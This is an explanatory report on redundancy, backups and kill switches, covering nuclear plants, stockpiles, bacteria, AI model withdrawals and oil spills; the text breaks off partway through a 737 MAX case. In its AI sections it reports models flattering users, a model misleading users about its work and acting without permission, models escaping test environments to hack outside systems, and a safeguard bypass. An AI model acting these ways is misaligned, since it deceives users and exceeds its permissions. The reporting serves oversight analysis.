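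Voting still reduced failures. Ron and colleagues formed every possible group of three programs, and the average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. Much of the gain came from outvoting one program that failed 10,469 times. The remaining programs averaged about 173 failures. About a third of the groups failed at least once. Those groups averaged about 416 failures and never had more than 419, so nearly all of them probably failed because of the same mistake. Voting removes errors unique to one program but not those that most programs in the group share.

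### AI models that make the same mistakes

People also use one AI model to check another, for example to grade its answers or review its decisions. This provides redundancy only if the checker catches errors the original model makes.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did pairs of accurate models from different companies.

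Comparing models' shared errors with random picking can overstate their excess agreement, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, corrected for this by looking at which wrong answers other models chose. Some excess agreement remained among their 38 models. They also used file compression to measure how much the models' free-form writing differed. The excess was about half as large among the most different pairs as among the most similar. A firm choosing a backup model could therefore measure how differently it writes from the main model instead of relying on the maker's name, though the relationship between writing differences and shared errors is modest.

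Better models may be worse backups for each other. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models to judge which of two answers was better. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three companies, were each right more than 90 percent of the time, but they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. By the study's formula, the three were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges.

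Adding five weaker open-weight models to a panel of six leading ones raised its effective number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8. But the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5 percent of the time, slightly less than the 93.3 percent for GPT, Claude and Grok alone, so independence is useful only if the extra judges are also accurate enough.

A majority vote among models can also miss a correct answer that one of them gives. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98 percent of questions, but their majority vote was right on only 84 percent, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model.

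People may be more independent checkers than a second model. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the forecasting errors of three older models, GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, had an average correlation of 0.77, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Among human forecasters, the usual range is 0.1 to 0.3. A human reviewer who is less accurate than a second model could still catch more of the first model's mistakes, depending on the size of the accuracy gap.

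### When more protection means less safety

So far the extra backup has been disappointing but harmless. *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (Sagan 2004) argues that it can also do damage. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, American officials rushed to put more guards at nuclear sites. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, warned that this could backfire in three ways:

- A new guard might be working for the terrorists, and one insider can defeat the others. This is a common-cause failure that the extra guard brings in.
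- Guards might take less care because they expect their colleagues to cope, which Sagan calls social shirking.
- An organisation that feels safer might take more risks, which Sagan calls overcompensation. It resembles moral hazard.

Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, accepted that these effects were possible but showed how much Sagan's illustration of shirking depended on the assumed drop in each guard's performance. In that illustration, a lone guard has a 75 percent chance of stopping an attack, and each extra guard takes 15 percentage points off every guard's chance. Bunn instead multiplied every guard's chance by 0.85 for each extra guard. The table shows the results for both versions, assuming that one guard's success is enough to stop the attack.

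| Guards | Each extra guard subtracts 15 points | Each extra guard multiplies by 0.85 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% |

Under Sagan's assumption, a site should have only two guards, and six are useless, while under Bunn's, the fifth and sixth guards add almost nothing but do little harm. Bunn considered his own assumption more plausible because many facilities employ large guard forces and seem to think them worthwhile. Guards might also be braver in larger forces. Some at American power stations had said they would probably run from an attack because they would be hopelessly outgunned.

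*How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) simulated adding guards to a security system, and the results supported two of Sagan's three mechanisms. A simulation can show that an effect is possible, but not how often it occurs. Bunn suggested comparing how forces of different sizes perform in the mock attacks that nuclear sites already stage.

### Backup power at Fukushima

The Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan had 13 emergency diesel generators for its six reactors. On March 11, 2011, an earthquake cut the plant off from the grid. The generators started as they should, according to the *Fukushima Nuclear Accident Analysis Report* by TEPCO, the plant's owner. About 41 minutes after the earthquake, a tsunami began to arrive. It flooded much of the site and left only one generator, at Unit 6, able to supply power. Three reactors melted down.

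The plant had thirteen generators, but ten stood in basements and needed seawater from pumps on the shore. The other three were air-cooled, and two of those stood on a ground floor, so the plant had some diversity. But according to TEPCO, the switchgear for Unit 2's ground-floor generator was in the basement of the same building. The flood therefore disabled that generator, which could not deliver power without its switchgear.

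The surviving generator was air-cooled, and engineers used it to cool Units 5 and 6, which did not melt down. This supports Marchant and Stevens's view that redundant systems made the accident less harmful. Waterproof switchgear might have saved a reactor, but a fourteenth generator in a basement would not have helped.

The flood is a clear case of common-cause failure, but it doesn't show that the extra generators made the plant more dangerous, which is Sagan's bolder claim. Better evidence for that claim is a 1990 design guide in which Japan's Nuclear Safety Commission told designers that they need not consider a long loss of all power, because they could expect someone to repair the grid or the emergency generators. The commission thus treated confidence in the backups as a reason not to prepare for their failure. This evidence is suggestive at best, because nobody can know whether the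 commission would have asked for more if plants had fewer generators.

Past breakdowns would also have been a poor guide to the beta factor. Generators usually fail to start because of worn parts or bad maintenance, so an engineer could study thousands of failures without finding one caused by a tsunami.

### One supplier behind many users

Organisations can also lose their redundancy by running the same software on their main and backup systems. On July 19, 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world. Microsoft estimated that it hit 8.5 million machines, less than one percent of all Windows computers, but they belonged to airlines, hospitals, banks and other large organisations. A company with a spare data centre could lose both sites if both ran the software.

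CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, which protected computers that had not yet received it but did not fix those that had already crashed. Many of these needed a technician to restart them by hand and delete a file. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days. In the earlier model of speed and capacity, this was a fast decision with little capacity to support it.

Some customers ran a slightly older version of the software so that other users would encounter any fault first. But that setting did not apply to the type of update that failed, which went to everyone at once. CrowdStrike later promised to release such updates in stages, which restores some of the missing redundancy because the early recipients act as a test for the rest.

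The same worry now applies to AI. *The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026) cites a 2024 survey by British regulators in which about three quarters of financial firms already used AI. A few companies supply the most capable models, and the computing infrastructure those models run on is even more concentrated. A bank might sign up a second AI provider as a backup and find that both run in the same data centres. If each provider is down 1 percent of the time and a tenth of the outages start with the shared supplier, the calculation is the same as for the pumps.

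A fallback sometimes shares a supplier with the service it replaces, although Shelby's paper is an argument and does not measure how often. On November 18, 2025, a fault at Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for many websites, disrupted both ChatGPT and Claude. An office that kept one as a spare for the other could have lost access to both.

Shelby's main advice is that "a fallback that is documented but not resourced is not a control". Suppose a bank uses an AI assistant to answer customers and keeps a staffed call centre in case the assistant fails. Cutting the call centre saves money every quiet year, and after enough cuts it could no longer handle the calls, even though it still appears in the bank's plans. Shelby recommends regular rehearsals, which would reveal the shortfall.

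A fallback helps only if someone notices that it is needed. An AI model can keep answering promptly while its answers get worse, perhaps because the provider has changed it. Monitoring that checks only whether the service is running will miss this. As a procedural measure, Shelby wants firms to decide in advance how many wrong answers count as a failure.

No firm can see how many others depend on its supplier. The United Kingdom has therefore given its Treasury the power to designate "critical third parties", suppliers whose failure could threaten the financial system. Regulators can then oversee these suppliers directly. The problem is probably best handled at the level of the whole financial system, but oversight alone does not give firms an alternative to a dominant supplier.

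### The mask stockpile in 2020

During the 2009 swine flu pandemic, the US Strategic National Stockpile sent out about 85 million N95 respirators, close-fitting masks that filter the air. The government did not replace most of them. When Covid-19 arrived in early 2020, the stockpile held about 12 million usable N95s and about 5 million expired ones. Officials estimated that the country could need 3.5 billion in a year if the pandemic was severe.

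Money was part of the reason. Congress set the stockpile's budget each year, usually at about $500 million to $600 million, and the managers gave priority to treatments for threats such as anthrax and smallpox. Hospitals do not normally buy those drugs, so hardly anyone would make them without a government order, whereas hospitals could buy masks for themselves.

That reasoning works for a hurricane or an attack on one city. But in the pandemic every country wanted masks at the same time, and many of the factories were in China, which needed the masks too. The stockpile's managers had in effect relied on the ordinary market as their backup, and the pandemic that made the stockpile necessary also caused that market to fail.

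At a dollar each, 85 million new masks would have cost $85 million, about a seventh of a year's budget. They would have covered less than ten days of the need officials estimated for a severe year. Refilling the stockpile would not have prevented the shortage, but even those few days would have been useful if factories were increasing production, and hospitals could have stretched the supply by giving masks only to the staff most at risk.

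A legislature could avoid the refilling problem with something like a back-up rule that automatically funds replacements after any large release from the stockpile. To keep supplies from expiring, its managers could sell some to hospitals each year and buy fresh ones. If masks last five years, for example, they could replace a fifth of them annually at little extra cost. This works for goods that hospitals use every day, but not for a smallpox drug.

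Concern about appearances, as well as money, can discourage stockpiling. Marchant and Stevens report that Japan's nuclear industry apparently did not stockpile robots for highly radioactive areas because owning them would suggest to the public that an accident was possible. A compulsory stockpile would solve this problem, because a company that complied would not be admitting that it thought an accident was possible.

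### Genetic kill switches and mutation

Shutting down an AI system may not work reliably, and Marchant and Stevens note that a highly advanced one might resist. Genetic kill switches are easier to study because biologists can count the cells that survive.

Early American guidelines on genetic engineering encouraged scientists to use a weakened strain of the bacterium *E. coli* that could not live outside the laboratory. Later designs kill the cell on a signal. In 2016 Clement Chan and colleagues described two in *E. coli*. Their "Deadman" switch makes a cell produce a lethal toxin when a chosen chemical disappears. Their "Passcode" switch keeps the cell alive only while a particular combination of chemicals is present. Both killed the bacteria efficiently in the laboratory, and biologists can change the signals to suit different uses.

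Kill switches can fail because cells mutate when they divide. Suppose one cell in a million has a random mutation that disables the toxin gene. A litre of dense culture contains about a trillion cells, so about a million of them would have a broken switch before anyone used it. Triggering the switch would kill the others and leave the survivors with all the food.

Natural selection can also disable a kill switch before anyone needs it. Many switches leak a little toxin even when they are off, which slows growth. If the leak makes normal cells grow 5 percent slower than mutants with a broken switch, mutants that start at one in a million cells will make up half the population after about 280 generations. For fast-growing bacteria, that can take a couple of weeks.

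A second toxin gene should make a kill switch much more reliable. If each gene fails independently in one cell in a million, both fail in one cell in a trillion. But if a single sensor controls both toxins, one mutation in the sensor can disable both, so the designer has to duplicate the sensor too. Marchant and Stevens cite a group of scientists who recommend combining several confinement methods for gene drives, which spread an engineered gene through a wild population, because any single method could fail.

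The US National Institutes of Health has recommended that fewer than one cell in 100 million should escape. Later switches have not always come close to that limit outside a flask. In 2017 Finn Stirling and colleagues described a switch that makes *E. coli* produce a toxin in the cold, so that it should die after leaving the body. They chose designs that resisted mutation, and the switch still worked after 140 generations in the laboratory. After ten days in the guts of mice, fewer than one cell in 100,000 escaped. That is a good result for a living animal, but it shows only that the escape rate was below a limit a thousand times looser than the recommended one. In 2022 Austin Rottinghaus and colleagues built redundancy into their switches for a gut bacterium and selectively killed it inside mice.

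Making cells depend on an artificial nutrient has given much lower escape rates. In 2015 George Church's group at Harvard redesigned essential proteins in *E. coli* to work only with an artificial amino acid, and found no escapees among hundreds of billions of cells. A random mutation is more likely to disable a gene than to repair one. A cell with a toxin gene can escape by disabling that gene, whereas a cell that depends on an artificial nutrient can escape only by repairing several proteins. However, designers must rebuild much of the organism, and someone must supply the nutrient wherever the organism is meant to work.

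The soil bacterium imagined earlier shows why escape rates matter. A hectare of topsoil weighs more than a thousand tonnes. If each gram held ten million of the engineered cells, the hectare would hold about 10 quadrillion. At an escape rate of one in 100,000, spraying the killing compound would leave 100 billion alive. At the recommended limit of one in 100 million, it would still leave 100 million. Whether the survivors recovered would depend on how well they competed with the other microbes in the soil.

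The compound might still be worth spraying, since 100 million bacteria in a field are likely to damage clover less than 10 quadrillion would, and the delay gives growers time to try something else. But the survivors would be mostly mutants, so a second dose would do little.

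## Withdrawing AI models from use: case reports

A genetic kill switch tends to leave some organisms alive, but a company that runs an AI model only on servers it controls can stop every copy at once. Anthropic did this in June 2026, after the US government ordered it to cut foreigners off from its two newest models. OpenAI has twice pulled back a model without being ordered to, once after release and once before.

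### Eighteen days without Fable 5

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share one underlying model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes it as better than all but the most skilled human experts at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic sold Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. It gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a small group of organisations for defensive work.

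| Date (2026) | What happened |
|---|---|
| June 9 | Anthropic releases both models |
| June 12 | The Commerce Department restricts foreign access, and Anthropic disables both models for everyone |
| June 16 | Bloomberg publishes the department's letter |
| June 23 | A company called Legion Legaltech challenges the order in court |
| June 26 | The government lets a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
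| June 30 | The department lifts the controls |
| July 1 | Fable 5 returns to users worldwide |

The withdrawal followed a report by Amazon researchers of a way to bypass one of Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, and its chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the report with White House officials on June 12, according to PBS's *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive*. The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 that afternoon. It covered every foreign national, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane, puts the time Anthropic had to comply at roughly 90 minutes. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for all customers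 that evening.

### Whether using a model is an export

The Commerce Department relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets it require a licence for sending sensitive technology abroad. It used an "is informed" letter, which tells a single company that it now needs a licence and takes effect immediately, without public notice or comment. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), the department had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but this was the first time the government had enforced export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

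The legal basis Commerce cited was a poor fit. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the department cited a rule about military intelligence users in certain countries, such as Russia and China, but applied it to foreigners from all countries. The department also cited its power to set interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security.

It is also unclear whether anyone had exported anything. Giving a foreigner a model's weights, the billions of numbers that make it work, would probably count as an export. But people who use Fable 5 over the internet receive only its answers, not its weights, and the department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules. The department could argue that access amounts to a slow transfer, because a rival can train its own model on enough of the answers (distillation).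 In January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export law to remote access, which suggests that many members thought existing law did not cover it.

### What Anthropic disputed and what it agreed to

Anthropic complied with the order but disputed the reasons for it. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company called the bypass narrow and said it knew of no harmful result. It added that applying this standard for withdrawing a model to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments". It later reported that every model it tested, including several weaker ones, could match the most serious result in Amazon's report.

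The company ran these tests itself, and it was preparing to sell shares to the public. But nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts also wrote to the government that Anthropic's models were "not uniquely good" at finding flaws. Their letter was about the models in general, so it does not establish how serious this particular bypass was.

The government's account came mostly from David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser. Sacks said officials had asked Anthropic to fix the fault or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused and put its consumer product ahead of safety. Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* reports that a senior official told Politico that export controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". The two accounts are compatible on the main facts. Anthropic seems to have declined to withdraw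 the model voluntarily, and the two sides disagree over whether the fault justified the request.

To get the controls lifted, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time. It also blocks harmless programming requests more often, and some users complained when the model returned. Anthropic promised to give government testers earlier access to its most capable models, tell officials about significant bypasses and set aside computing power for joint research. In the letter ending the controls, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reserved the right to impose them again if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

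### A switch without a procedure

Anthropic already had the means to withdraw the hosted model because customers reach it over the internet. It could therefore disable the model within hours and restore it a day after the controls ended. Under the earlier framework of speed and capacity, this response would be close to ideal, and much faster and more complete than most recalls of drugs or vehicles.

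The switch was also crude, cutting off Americans who could have kept using Fable 5 if Anthropic had been able to verify nationality. The order covered foreign researchers on Anthropic's staff, so it risked locking out some of the people who might have fixed the fault.

Withdrawing one product completely may also do little good if people can get the same help elsewhere. If Anthropic's tests are right, an attacker who lost Fable 5 could have switched to another model, while defenders lost a tool they were using. But the shutdown might have prevented serious harm if Sacks was right that the bypass gave access to a working cyberweapon. Anthropic's evidence is more detailed, and the letter it received gave no specifics.

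The procedure governing the withdrawal was much less developed than the means of carrying it out. Four House members, two from each party, asked Commerce in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026) what test it had applied, whether it had held other models, including open-weight ones, to the same standard, and what would lead it to lift the order. No statute sets such a test for AI models. Anthropic received only hours of warning, and Spencer Fane points out that even the letter ending the dispute did not provide for notice, a hearing or an appeal if the controls returned.

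Some of this could have waited until after the shutdown. Congress could borrow from the interim final rule and let Commerce suspend a model overnight, as long as Commerce published its reasons within a week and the suspension ended after a month unless an independent panel agreed to extend it.

A common scale for the seriousness of a bypass would help such a panel. Anthropic is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would measure how much a bypass adds to what attackers can do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it allows, how hard it is to use and how easily others could find it. According to Anthropic, the June bypass would have scored low on the first measure. But the drafters all have products at stake, so a government that adopted the scale would still need to do its own scoring.

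Customers could still use Claude Opus 4.8 and Anthropic's other models, but these were only a partial fallback. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a guide from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, warns that a company may have to check a replacement against its own policies and sector rules before using it. Spencer Fane adds that many contracts cover short outages and permanent loss, but not an 18-day suspension. Relying on a few providers, a problem already familiar from banking, makes that gap more serious.

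### Critics and defenders

Critics objected mainly to how the government acted. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser on AI, called the order "simply cartoonish" (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). Japan Today reported similar complaints from supporters of more regulation, including the group Americans for Responsible Innovation, which objected to impulsive decisions and political favouritism. The suspicion of favouritism had some basis. The Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic months before the June order, after the company refused to let the military use its models without restrictions on surveillance and autonomous weapons, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order.

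European politicians objected to the dependence it exposed. Bruno Retaillau, a French presidential candidate, said that a nation relying on others for technology "can be unplugged overnight".

Some defenders thought Anthropic had brought this on itself by advertising how dangerous its models were. The cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus wrote, "Eventually a government takes you at your word." Days earlier, Amodei had argued that the government should be able to block a model with unacceptable risks, provided it relied on outside assessment and there were protections against arbitrary decisions.

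The better defence is that officials had little time and a report from a credible source, and that they could reverse a mistaken shutdown but perhaps not a successful cyberattack. That justifies acting on June 12 more than it justifies going 18 days without independent review. Officials also later asked OpenAI to limit the initial release of its GPT-5.6 models to approved customers, which weakens the claim that the government acted purely out of spite.

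The missing test may now exist. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* says that the administration reportedly finished a voluntary framework for the most advanced models in early August but declined to publish it.

### Two faults at OpenAI

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it excessively flattering. Users posted examples of it praising plainly bad ideas. On April 27, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions as a stopgap, and on April 28 it began restoring the previous version. The restoration took about a day.

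OpenAI later explained that its tests before release had looked good and that users in a small trial had liked the update. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company released the update anyway. It had no test for flattery, and asking users whether they liked the answers was a poor way to find the fault because many people enjoy being flattered. OpenAI later promised to let concerns like those of its testers block a release.

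In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, a model due out in October. Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted* reports that the model wrote better than its predecessor and handled complex work alone, but in internal tests it sometimes misled users about what it had done and continued tasks without asking permission. According to AFP's *OpenAI cancels release of newest model due to safety concerns* (2026), OpenAI confirmed on September 28 that the model had not met the company's safety standards.

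| Case | Who found the fault | How long the public had the model | What people used instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, 2025 | Users | Three days | The previous version |
| Fable 5, 2026 | Researchers at Amazon | Three days | Older Claude models, or competitors' |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 | OpenAI's own testers | Never released | GPT-6 Astra |

The Astra decision is consistent with OpenAI's 2025 promise, but the company was under unusual pressure. A Senate subcommittee was about to hold a hearing on rogue AI agents, and Florida was suing OpenAI. It is hard to know whether the company would have made the same decision without this pressure. Outsiders also cannot tell how far the model fell short, since OpenAI ran the tests and set the standard.

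These three cases show that a provider can switch off a widely used model within hours. They give very little evidence of how often providers catch faults in time, because a company can reverse an update without announcing it, and nobody counts the models that should have been withdrawn but weren't. Some faults were also harder to notice than others, since millions of people could see the flattery, but it took specialists looking for a weakness in a safeguard to notice one.

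Cancelling a release also does not prevent harm during testing. OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Anthropic then reported that Claude had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during tests. No customer was using the models for these tasks, so preventing the intrusions would have required better containment, not taking a product off sale.

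### What the European Commission can order

The European Union has a written procedure for withdrawing a model. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes three powers that escalate:

1. The Commission can demand documents and information from a developer.
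2. If that is not enough, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts, with access to the source code if necessary.
3. It can then require changes. At the extreme, it can have the developer restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

Article 93 of the EU AI Act allows officials to hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer before requesting these measures. If the developer offers to reduce a risk that could affect the whole Union, the Commission can make the offer legally binding and close the matter. Lutnick's letter was also based on commitments, but their exact terms remain undisclosed.

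A developer that refuses a measure can be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under a rule the Act borrows from EU product law, the Commission must give a company at least ten working days to respond before acting, except in an emergency, and must state its grounds. EU courts can review the decision. Ten working days is much longer than 90 minutes, so if a bypass were as dangerous as Sacks claimed, the Commission would have to use the emergency exception.

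By early December 2026 the Commission had used only the first of its powers. In October it wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's hacks. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* reports that each company received two requests and that the replies arrived on November 24. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* says formal proceedings could begin in December or January. A Commission spokesperson said only that officials were assessing the replies.

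The investigation could fail on a point of law. The Act exempts research, and Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, notes that legal experts have questioned whether it covers incidents during testing. The Commission could answer that developers of the riskiest models must also assess and reduce risks that arise during development. If the Commission loses that argument, the EU could withdraw a dangerous model from customers but would have little say over the same model inside the laboratory.

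Staffing may also be a problem. Christoph cites a report recommending that the EU employ at least 160 people to supervise these models by 2030, and describes the unit now responsible for the riskiest ones as small. The slow start is therefore poor evidence of how the Commission would handle an emergency, but it suggests that a contested withdrawal would take months.

### Finding out that something is wrong

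In June the warning reached the government because one company's chief executive could speak directly to the White House. American states have begun to set up a more regular way to report such concerns. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Members of the public can also report incidents. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, gives developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue 72 hours to report.

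These duties would probably not have covered the June bypass. California's definition includes thefts of model weights and losses of control that cause death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially increases such a risk. It does not include a reported weakness in a safeguard that has harmed nobody. The hack of Hugging Face is harder to classify, but it injured nobody either. The high threshold keeps the office from being overwhelmed by trivial reports, but it also means that officials will hear of many faults only after someone has been hurt.

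The threshold matters more than speed here. A 72-hour deadline would be too slow for a fault like the one in June if it were as serious as officials feared, though a developer that expects trouble can report sooner. The larger weakness is that the duty to report falls on the company with the most to lose from it. Amazon's researchers had less reason to keep quiet, and a law that required or protected reports from outside testers would make use of people like them.

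Neither state law creates a procedure for ordering a model off the market, so if California learned of a dangerous fault, it might have to depend on the developer or the federal government to respond. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, requires developers of the riskiest models to report serious incidents to the Commission office that can seek a withdrawal.

### Models that nobody can take back

All these withdrawals depended on the developer holding the only copies. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, so anyone can download them and run the model on their own hardware. The developer then cannot disable those copies or know who is using them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave this as the reason for delaying an open-weight model in the summer of 2025 to run more safety tests.

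A developer that finds a fault in an open-weight model can delete the official download, publish a corrected version and ask cloud companies to stop offering the old one. These steps would protect most ordinary users, many of whom reach the models through cloud companies and would welcome the correction. They would not stop someone who wants the faulty version, because copies spread to other sites and private computers. People can also retrain a downloaded model to remove its safeguards, so they could undo even a perfect correction.

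Suppose hosted services account for 90 percent of an open-weight model's use and all of them withdraw it. If harm were proportional to use, this would stop 90 percent of the harm. If 90 percent of the harm came from people who run private copies to avoid being watched, it would stop only 10 percent. The share stopped is probably closer to 10 percent for deliberate misuse and to 90 percent for accidental faults such as bad medical advice.

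Withdrawing a hosted model also achieves less when open-weight models have the same abilities. Anthropic said Kimi K2.7 was among the models that could reproduce the result in Amazon's report, and its Chinese developer, Moonshot, usually publishes its models' weights. If Anthropic was right and K2.7's weights are public, the June order could remove Fable 5 worldwide without removing the ability that worried officials.

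If someone stole the weights of a model that Anthropic hosts, Anthropic could shut down its own servers, but the thief's copy would keep running. The value of a kill switch for a hosted model therefore depends on how well the developer protects the weights.

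## Why combine the two kinds: three cases compared

In June 2026 Anthropic could switch off a model within hours, but the government had no settled procedure for ordering it to do so. The developer of an open-weight model can decide quickly but cannot disable the copies. Marchant and Stevens recommend "a mix of procedural and substantive measures", which would address both problems. They mostly assert this rather than argue for it, but the argument is easy to reconstruct.

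### The argument for a mix

Monitoring helps officials act sooner, but it is of little use if they lack the power to act on what they find. A stockpile or a recall system can stop harm, but only once somebody decides to use it. Without somebody assigned to maintain it, it also deteriorates, as the national mask stockpile did. Each kind of measure should therefore be more useful when the other is in place, as in the speed and capacity model.

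Marchant and Stevens's own example of a system missing one of the two kinds is the US Department of Agriculture. By their account, its rules ended its authority over a modified crop on approval, so it could not have acted on later reports that the crop was harming neighbouring plants. They think this probably made the department too cautious before approval, because it knew it could not correct a mistake. The department replaced those rules in 2020, but a federal court struck down the replacement in December 2024 and restored the old ones. The gap is smaller for crops that make their own pesticide, since the EPA regulates the pesticide and can cancel its approval.

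The argument has two weak points. A backup that starts automatically does not need anyone to decide to use it. Some harms end as soon as people stop using a product, so an order to stop may be enough without stored equipment.

### Three cases on the same points

The table compares an oil spill, an aircraft and a vaccine.

| | Deepwater Horizon, 2010 | Boeing 737 MAX, 2018–2019 | RotaShield, 1998–1999 |
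|---|---|---|---|
| Time to detect | Minutes for the explosion, three days for the leak | Nine days from the first crash to a warning for pilots | About ten months from approval |
| Time to decide | Almost none, since everyone wanted the well shut | 135 days from the first crash to the US grounding | Weeks, on 15 reports |
| Capacity ready | Relief wells, which take months to drill | Grounding worked at once, but the repair took 20 months | Doctors could stop at once, and a fund paid injured families |
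| Harm done | 11 deaths and about 4.9 million barrels of oil | 346 deaths, 157 of them in the second crash | About 100 bowel obstructions and at least one death |

### Deepwater Horizon: a plan without equipment

On April 20, 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 workers, and oil began to escape from BP's Macondo well, a mile under the Gulf of Mexico. BP had revised its response plan for the Gulf less than ten months earlier, according to the cover page of its *Regional Oil Spill Response Plan* (2009). Legal Planet's *Another information gap in the Gulf* (2010) points out that the plan's worst case was a blowout of up to 250,000 barrels a day, which BP suggested it could handle. BP could not handle the actual flow, which was about 60,000 barrels a day at first.

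HeraldNet's *BP's spill plans badly flawed, analysis shows* reports that the Associated Press found glaring errors in the plan. BP listed as a wildlife expert a professor who had died in 2005, and it included walruses among the Gulf's sensitive animals. Both errors remained in the 2009 revision. President Obama's National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling concluded that the response capacity in the industry's plans "did not exist". Only the Minerals Management Service had to approve the plans, and it showed few of them to the Coast Guard or government scientists and none to the public.

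*Stopping the Spill*, a paper by the commission's staff, reconstructs the response. The only proven ways to stop the leak were to close the blowout preventer, a stack of valves on top of the well, or to drill a relief well, which BP expected to take about 100 days. The preventer failed. For nearly ten days engineers tried to close one of its valves through a control panel that operated a different one, because the rig's owner had changed the plumbing without properly recording it. BP then tried to place a 98-ton steel dome over the main leak, but icy crystals of gas and water clogged it before it was in position.

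BP had enough money. One contractor recalled, "Whatever you needed, you got it", and said that BP would buy a machine shop if it could not jump the queue there. Even so, the oil flowed for 87 days, until BP closed a capping stack, a device similar to a small blowout preventer, on top of the well. GAO's *Interior Has Strengthened Its Oversight of Subsea Well Containment* (2012) reports that the equipment the industry now keeps ready is mainly existing technology with some modifications. So a company could probably have built a capping stack before the accident. At the average rate of flow, capping the well after 30 days would have kept about 3.2 million barrels out of the Gulf. BP has argued that the government's estimate of the total was 20 to 50 percent too high, which would lower that figure proportionally.

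The last stage of the response shows what a procedure can add once the equipment exists. If the well was damaged, closing the cap could force oil sideways into the rock and cause a worse leak. Before closing it for a pressure test, BP and the government agreed what to do at each pressure. Below 6,000 pounds per square inch, BP would reopen the well within six hours. Between 6,000 and 7,500, the test could run for 24 hours, and above 7,500 it could run for 48.

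The pressure reading was just over 6,600. The government's science advisers concluded that oil was leaking into the rock and that BP should reopen the well. Kevin Cook, a Coast Guard admiral, reminded officials that they had agreed to allow 24 hours for a reading like this one. Overnight, Paul Hsieh, a government scientist, used a phone photograph of the pressure readings to build a model that explained the readings without a leak. Officials kept the cap shut, and the well did not leak.

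A good outcome doesn't prove that the rule was a good one, since the advisers could have been right. But officials had set its limits with a margin for error. They would accept a leak of 20,000 barrels, a fifth of what scientists thought it would take for oil to reach the sea floor. The rule also gave Hsieh a night to work on the problem, which he probably would not have had if the decision had been made under pressure that evening.

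### The 737 MAX: a power that nobody used

On October 29, 2018, a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. Software on the plane had pushed the nose down repeatedly because of a false reading from one sensor. Nine days after the crash, the FAA ordered airlines to tell pilots how to respond.

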